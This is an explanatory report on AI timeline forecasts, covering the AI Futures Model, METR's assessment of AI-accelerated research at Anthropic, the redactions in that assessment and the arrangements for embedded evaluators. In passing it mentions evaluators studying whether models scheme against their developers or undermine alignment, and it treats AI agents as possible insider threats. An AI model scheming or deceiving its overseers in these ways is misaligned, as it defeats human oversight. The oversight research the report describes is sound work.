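The scenario came with some fairly simple timeline models. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced them with the AI Futures Model, which simulates an AI company's progress over time. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used to train the best model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company with twice the chips and algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. More effective compute gives more capable AI, which speeds up research and makes the algorithms still more efficient. The model also assumes the supply of chips and researchers will grow more slowly in later years.

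The simulation's predicted date for the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute such a system would take. Nobody can observe this amount, so the forecasters estimate it by extrapolating something they can observe. They now have three methods for doing this.

**Time horizons.** METR tests AI systems on software tasks and compares the results with how long skilled people take to do them. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. When Lifland recorded his interview, the latest figure was about 14 hours, up from perhaps two a year earlier. Forecasters extend that trend to a horizon that seems long enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, but they don't know what that horizon is. In December Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years.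 Going from one month to 100 years takes about ten doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the two answers are almost three and a half years apart.

The group fits a curve relating a broad index of AI capability to the leading company's annual revenue, which has so far risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. They then guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is an attractive measure because customers pay for real usefulness. But it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers, and the target figure is again a guess.

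**Uplift** is how many times faster a company's engineers write software with AI, so a doubling in speed is an uplift of 2x. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made uplift their preferred basis for forecasting in August, because they have a much better idea of what uplift an Automated Coder implies than of what time horizon it implies.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods feed into the same simulation and the forecasters chose the inputs themselves. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the output of a simple version of the uplift method before he set his own numbers for it.

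### The uplift method, worked through

An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. They assume it doubles at a steady rate. The calculation needs three numbers, and Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were:

- a current uplift of 2x;
- a doubling time of 5 months for the gain;
- an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder.

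The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) doublings, or about 4.25. At 5 months each they take 21 months, and 21 months from August 2026 is May 2028. In general:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

People disagree most about the current uplift. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4x on average. The doubling time could also be shorter than 5 months. Here is how the date moves, with the target fixed at 20x:

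| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Date if the gain doubles every 5 months | Date if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 6.57 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2x | 4.25 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 2.66 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The dates span two years, and each of the inputs has some evidence behind it. The choice of target affects the date less. The full AI Futures Model has an uplift of 32x at the Automated Coder milestone, and using that figure as the target with Kokotajlo's other estimates delays the date by only three or four months.

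The 3.5-month doubling time comes from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. The gain grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which is about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually large jump in Anthropic's models. Employees may well overestimate how much AI helps them. If they always report three times the true gain, the doubling time is unaffected because both surveys are inflated equally, but the starting point is far too high. If growing enthusiasm inflated the second survey more, the doubling time is wrong as well. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, who both thought the growth was slower.

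Better measurements may be hard to get. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP and worked at METR at the time, said that METR could no longer really measure uplift because nobody wanted to work without AI.

### After the Automated Coder

The rest of the forecast depends mainly on research taste, which the model treats as a multiplier on experiments, so a researcher with twice the taste gets twice as much from the same chips. Better taste leads to more efficient algorithms, which lead to AI with better taste, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. If taste improves fast enough to overcome this growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating even without new chips.

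With the typical settings in the original *AI 2027* model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the December revision, with Lifland's settings and only taste improving, each takes 1.2 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, an endless series of doublings would take 20 months with a factor of 0.7 (6 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 20), though in reality progress would hit some physical limit first. With a factor of 1.2, ten doublings would take 13 years.

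The full model predicts faster progress than the second figure implies, because it also allows for more chips and better coding. Lifland is also unsure of the factor, and in 38% of his simulations the doublings get faster. He told AXRP that his overall median for the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, with perhaps a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten.

### How the forecasts moved

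The table gives medians and uses AGI in the strict, top-expert sense. The April 2026 entries for AGI are approximate and apply the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project announced that month.

| Milestone | When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| AGI | January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| AGI | December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
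| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

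Kokotajlo held his 2027 median for more than two years. According to the AI Futures Project's January 2026 record, he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They forecast when AI would master a set of research tests and added time for the parts of the job that the tests leave out. Kokotajlo suspected that a slowdown in the gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had also made him more willing to agree. In August he moved the median to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, and by November he was saying "around 2030" because events were running behind the scenario.

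Lifland's median moved the other way until spring 2025. It was 2060 in 2021, and he brought it forward when AI did much better on mathematics and general-knowledge tests than he had expected. He then moved it to 2032 and later 2031 based on early results from the group's timeline models. In July 2025 he pushed it back to 2033 after correcting errors in those models, and after an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. He moved it to 2035 after early results from the new model.

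The largest single revision came more from changes to the model than from developments in AI. With Lifland's settings, the December model put the superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder, about five years later than the most comparable version of the old model did. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to the old model's overestimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored that improvements get harder to find, and it contained a bug. New estimates of the time-horizon trend, slower growth in chips and staff, and the need for computing power to run experiments each added about a year.

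If correcting a model can move its forecast by five years, other mistakes are likely to turn up. In December, Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he added about a year and a half, mostly to allow for errors he hadn't found.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered their estimates of the current doubling time for time horizons, because Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024 and METR had updated its test. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered, from three years to one, the 80%-reliability time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. The AI Futures Project also noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

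The August changes were smaller and came largely from the two new methods. Kokotajlo moved the combined result one month earlier to reflect how closely events were following *AI 2027*. His median is six months earlier than the simple uplift calculation gives. The full model allows the gain to double faster as AI takes over more of the work.

In August Kokotajlo and Lifland were still more than two years apart, and they differed more about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and a 90% date of 2050. All three thought it could arrive very soon, with 10% dates in the first half of 2027, but they disagreed about how long it might take if it didn't.

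### Grading the scenario

The group has also checked the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) worked out a pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026 the overall pace was about 65%, and most of the non-numerical predictions were on schedule. By August, with more data, they put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them. They calculated that at a 75% pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

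The individual results vary a lot. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the group expected AI to improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Time horizons grew as fast as in a typical run of the group's 2025 model, but only two-thirds as fast as on the curve it originally published, which it had drawn incorrectly. Uplift was behind schedule, mainly because the group had overestimated it at the start.

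The scenario was most clearly wrong about China. In it, China's leader has begun by mid-2026 to nationalise AI research, pool the leading companies' work and build an enormous protected data centre beside a nuclear power station. The forecasters, who say they aren't China experts, thought in August that they would probably have heard if anything like this had happened. They judged their technical prediction, that Chinese models would be about six months behind, to be basically right. The error has little bearing on when AGI will arrive, but it matters for how the companies would behave, since OpenBrain's leaders keep going largely because a mobilised China is close behind them.

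They also expected AI to become a bigger public concern than polls showed, which they called their largest error, and they were too optimistic about security. In the story, OpenBrain can by now defend itself against criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The forecasters doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI met that standard if the companies' own AI agents counted as potential insiders.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, which gave them room to be lenient, but they published the full list and chose a harsher average than they could have. In February, averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median prediction would have given 84%. More importantly, the grades cover only the least dramatic part of the story. The jump to superintelligence, the deception and the committee vote all come in 2027, and good predictions about revenue and coding tests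 are weak evidence for any of them.

### Objections to the modelling

The best-known critique, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), came two months after the scenario, from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. It examined the code behind the forecast and objected above all to its treatment of time horizons. The forecasters thought there was a good chance that each doubling of the time horizon would come faster than the last, and in their first model each one took 10% less time than the one before.

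Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months, at which point the time horizon is infinite. A system that can manage only one-minute tasks gets there on the same day as one that can manage ten-hour tasks, as long as their first doublings take equally long. So much of the reason for an early date is the shape of the curve, and Lifland has said that he chose 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, accepts this objection. Its author had already tried the group's code and set the chance of such a curve to about zero.

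Lifland still defends the curve's accelerating shape. He expects AI eventually to beat the best humans at tasks of any length, and a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite. He also thinks the later doublings need fewer new skills. A worker who can carry out a 100-year project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and needs to learn little more for a 500-year one, but going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many different things. This makes some acceleration plausible, but it doesn't establish when it starts or how strong it is. Lifland accepts that forecasters will have to rely on intuition for this until they find a trend that more of them agree on. The newer model at least uses a range of values instead of the single figure of 0.9.

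He corrected several other faults after titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, pointed them out. Lifland and titotal still disagree about the purpose of the exercise. titotal wants a model to have a strong theoretical justification or a record of matching data before anyone acts on it, and was alarmed that people were making life decisions based on this one. Lifland answered that the model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see the reasoning and find the errors. They can both be right, since a model can be worth publishing but too weak to justify a decision like dropping out of university.

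Thomas Kwa, who shares the group's general outlook, later criticized the AI Futures Model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He pointed out that the model has 33 adjustable parameters, and that changing just the one that controls how fast the doublings accelerate could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The group conceded much of this in August. They listed disagreement about the acceleration among the huge weaknesses of the time-horizon method, and gave uplift the most weight partly because uplift's results depend much less on the assumed acceleration.

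Kwa built an alternative with eight parameters and no time horizons. It tracks the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work almost instantly and people do the rest, research goes 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as fast, so it doubles in speed when AI does half the work and goes a hundred times as fast when AI does 99%. He assumed that AI already did between a quarter and half of the work in January 2026. Even with some deliberately cautious assumptions, including that AI never completely takes over the last human tasks, the median date for 99% automation was 2032. The table above omits this milestone because it is neither the Automated Coder nor AGI.

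Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it down. He defined a wall as growth in chips and staff falling off around 2030 while companies find no new way to turn money into better AI. He built his own model in about 15 hours and took some of its parameters from other timeline models, so its agreement with the AI Futures Project is weaker evidence than an independent measurement would be.

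## The November 2026 measurement of AI-driven research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for most of the change. Anthropic had shown METR an unusual amount of internal data, but it then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

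METR had earlier tried to measure AI's help directly by timing programmers as they worked with and without it, but many now refused to work without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that METR also couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. At Anthropic, METR instead measured how fast the models were getting better, then asked what could explain the change.

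### What METR did and found

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

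The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It has recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

The interval is based on only one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for that lower figure. One is that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so including the rivals' scores would distort the comparison. Overall,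 METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3.

METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the first part of it, in late 2025. Its reasons for the 80% figure were redacted.

### Other explanations for the jump

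Anthropic released Mythos, a larger class of model than its Opus line, during the period METR studied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's graph rules out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. His reason is that the graph includes unreleased models, and the released models alone would leave that possibility open. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fits well, which would mean that Anthropic is still speeding up, but by less.

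*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous LessWrong writer began in 2024, raises a more basic challenge. Perhaps Anthropic got the same gain from training models to reason at length by reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, finds that the industry's best scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time developers started this kind of training. nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their trend also became about twice as steep. Nobody credits AI coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

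This explanation fits the public data and METR's own view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's guess about what is driving the pace now, and outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the evidence for that guess is secret. Later data should help, because a new training method ought to steepen the trend only once, as seems to have happened at OpenAI, while AI that is improving AI research should keep steepening it. But a year of scores is probably too short to show the trend steepening a second time.

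### Why well-specified tasks may mislead

AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks. These tasks have a clear answer, such as a mathematics problem or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Developers can grade them automatically, so they can train models on enormous numbers of them. A benchmark index made up of such tasks therefore covers the skills that training improves most easily.

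The choice of task can affect whether an acceleration appears. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The fourth used a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and progress on it continued along a straight line. Epoch AI suggests that developers' reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of work.

Much of a researcher's job is closer to the fourth measure. Researchers have to decide which question deserves a month of computing time, whether a strange result is a discovery or a bug, and when to give up on an idea. If these skills are improving at their old rate, Anthropic's index could rise twice as fast while its models remain mediocre at directing research. But AI research contains more well-specified work than most fields. For example, researchers can measure numerically whether a change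 makes training cheaper or lowers a model's error. Doubling the pace of progress on well-specified tasks could therefore speed up AI research a good deal while providing very little evidence about law or medicine.

### From 2x to a forecast of 2027

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives about the same answer. If an index rises 1.9 times as fast as before, the gain is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which makes the speedup 1.72x. Using METR's round figure of 2x instead gives 1.8x.

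Uncertainty about the total speed-up makes AI's contribution uncertain too. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, its contribution would be about 1.24x if the total were 1.3x, and 2.6x if the total were 3x. Ryan Greenblatt, whose views had influenced Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts, had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x this year, so the lower figure would hardly have been surprising.

At 1.7x, the result was a shock to the AI Futures Project. It put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In forecasts the group had published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's settings gave a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. The forecasters then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several new ways:

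| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can automate | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs that reach 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |

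The last date is the earliest partly because the full model allows further automation to speed up research, while simply extending the trend in research taste or automation does not. The date moves later if the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026. The group also consulted a simple model by Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could speed up its own development. In that model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

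After considering these results, all the forecasters brought the likely arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher forward to 2027 and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

The February date is the least reliable. It is based only on the runs that match the surprising result, a small and unusual set from a model that had just failed. If the model failed because its structure is wrong, those runs will be misleading too. The group looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. It also published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought these were very unlikely to change the main result.

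The other dates agree more closely than independent estimates might, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic. Two use what its employees or managers say about their own productivity or automation. A flaw in how the company measures itself could shift several dates in the table in the same direction.

### Why 1.7x faster progress needs much faster staff

Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a company whose researchers became 1.7 times as productive would not make progress 1.7 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

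AI progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly improve the algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, and total progress doubles while the supply of chips keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must be improving three times as fast as before. If they normally account for two-thirds, they must be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

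Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need chips. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, using a standard economic formula in which the speed of algorithmic research is the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power. With computing power unchanged, the 2x to 3x speed-up in research therefore corresponds to a 4x to 9x speed-up in labour.

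By the same calculation, if algorithms account for between half and two-thirds of normal progress, they must improve 2 to 2.4 times as fast as normal for total progress to be 1.7 times as fast. That takes a labour speed-up of about 4x to 6x. If staff were 1.7 times as productive, total progress would be only 15–20% faster.

Cotra then adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A company that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy improvements faster, so it needs more and more labour to maintain that pace. She estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take perhaps a 10x speedup, with each researcher getting ten days of working time for every calendar day. This is a much bigger advantage than replacing each researcher with ten who must coordinate with one another. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12x from their internal models.

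That match is less reassuring than it looks, because estimates of how much more labour it takes to double progress vary widely. In July a researcher at METR (2026) guessed about 3.5x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed 5x, thought the AI Futures Model implied about 8x, and objected to a statement by Anthropic that implied about 40x. A real 12x should have produced far more than a doubling if 3.5x is enough, and could not have produced a doubling if it takes 40x.

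Employees' reports have problems too. The METR researcher gave several reasons why output at Anthropic could grow faster than useful research. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same job. It may also make people over twenty times faster at writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which is worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code.

### What a bottleneck would do

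The square-root formula optimistically assumes that more labour always speeds up research. Research might instead involve waiting that no amount of clever labour can remove, because some experiments take a fixed time to run on the available chips. If a third of the time it now takes to improve an algorithm is unavoidable waiting, research can never go more than three times as fast, however much the rest speeds up.

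| Labour speed-up | Algorithmic research under the square-root formula | Algorithmic research if a third of the time is fixed waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.5x |
| 100x | 10x | 2.9x |
| 1,000x | 32x | 3.0x |

The two assumptions give similar results at 10x, roughly where Cotra thinks Anthropic is now, but very different results at 100x. So even a perfectly accurate measurement of a doubling today would provide little evidence about whether the next doubling is possible.

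Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar distinction. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for an early date for AI that can do all AI research, but only moderate evidence for an explosive acceleration after that. A doubling without more chips is evidence against the view of economists who expected a severe bottleneck from the start, but he had always found it more plausible that a shortage of computing power would limit progress later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, and a company can't discover those by thinking harder with its existing chips.

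METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for the 2027 forecasts, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

### A second signal, from OpenAI

On 22 November OpenAI released a different kind of data, showing how well thirteen of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, could predict code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. The usual measure is perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

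*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from shrinking by about 2% a year to shrinking by about 14%. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model, so the break doesn't depend on it.

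These data avoid one of the objections to the Anthropic study. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a base model's loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. The late arrival of reasoning training therefore cannot explain the break at OpenAI.

Fixes to OpenAI's pretraining might explain the break. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the two years before it. OpenAI's president described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research bearing fruit at once. OpenAI could then have used chips it had been unable to use well, and loss would have dropped quickly for a while without any help from AI systems doing research. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. The steep part of the line also covers less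 than a year, and the test text is code, which OpenAI has had good reason to focus on.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. On 5 December three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how much they gain from writing at greater length before they answer. If so, a better base model need not score proportionately better on the finished tests. For now, OpenAI's data make it more likely that something changed in AI research in 2026, but they don't measure how much of the change came from AI.

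### What Anthropic showed and what it withheld

No company had to grant METR access, but Anthropic gave it data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models, analyses of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, and forecasts for a future model. This was a considerable step in telling outsiders the truth about dangerous abilities, because the finding was likely to bring calls for Anthropic to slow down.

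Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it all together.

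Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the redacted pages explained which methods had doubled its pace, publishing them could have helped every rival do the same. That would be bad for safety, and Anthropic would also lose its lead. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or to protect that lead. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the study but would have preferred fewer redactions. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

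### The August risk report

The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In its August 2026 report on the risks of its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but said the pace had not yet doubled. A doubling was a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

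Anthropic can fairly say that its public wording matched its best guess, but the guess was so close to the threshold that the uncertainty mattered most, and only the private version expressed it. A reader of the public report would have concluded that the company was safely below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models.

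Like the August report, Anthropic's February risk report drew criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. The argument relied on a staff survey with problems in its sample size and wording, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

### The evaluators' terms

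In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The company set out the arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would show that information to evaluators, who could publish their conclusions and reasoning.

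Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require certain redactions. Anthropic said evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. In it, Anthropic admits that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund the evaluators.

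Before the terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do the job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of its staff. METR is also small, and Anthropic can take back any power METR has over it. METR's willingness to contradict the August report, and to say how much Anthropic had removed from its own study, counts against the suspicion that friendship would keep it quiet. But METR still lacks the independent power of bank examiners, whom a bank cannot dismiss because it dislikes their findings.

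OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced pilots with METR, Goodfire, Transluce and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Each pilot has an agreed scope. The groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

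Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to learn whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. That right could prove as useful as the access, because METR's equivalent right is the only reason the public knows how much of the Anthropic evidence is missing.

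NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, though he thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators and noted that nobody had forced it to act. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz hoped the pilots would lead to the fuller access Altman had described.

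## What other forecasters expect, from company heads to sceptics

Other forecasters' dates for AGI run from the end of 2026 to 2050 and beyond. Some forecasters are predicting a different milestone from the AI Futures Project's, and the earliest dates mostly come from people who run AI companies and need investors.

### The heads of the companies

In October 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, but might totally fail to meet these goals. In early September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* that the company still hoped to meet the second on time. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that Altman repeated the announcement at OpenAI's developer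 conference on 29 September.

The March 2028 goal is more modest than its name suggests. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it in a plan published in June 2026. They expected AI systems working with human researchers to do a considerable share of OpenAI's research by then, according to 赵's *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. They also wrote that automating everything was not the future they wanted. A company could reach that goal and still depend on its human researchers, so the date is not a forecast of the Superhuman AI Researcher, let alone of AGI. OpenAI also decides what counts as an intern or a considerable share.

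Altman has been vaguer about AGI itself. In a podcast that 龙 summarised in July (*Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*), he called AGI very close and said GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, though he admitted he might be too confident about OpenAI's coming models. Two months later, reporters asked Greg Brockman whether GPT-6 Astra could herald AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he answered, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Nobody can check either remark without a definition of AGI.

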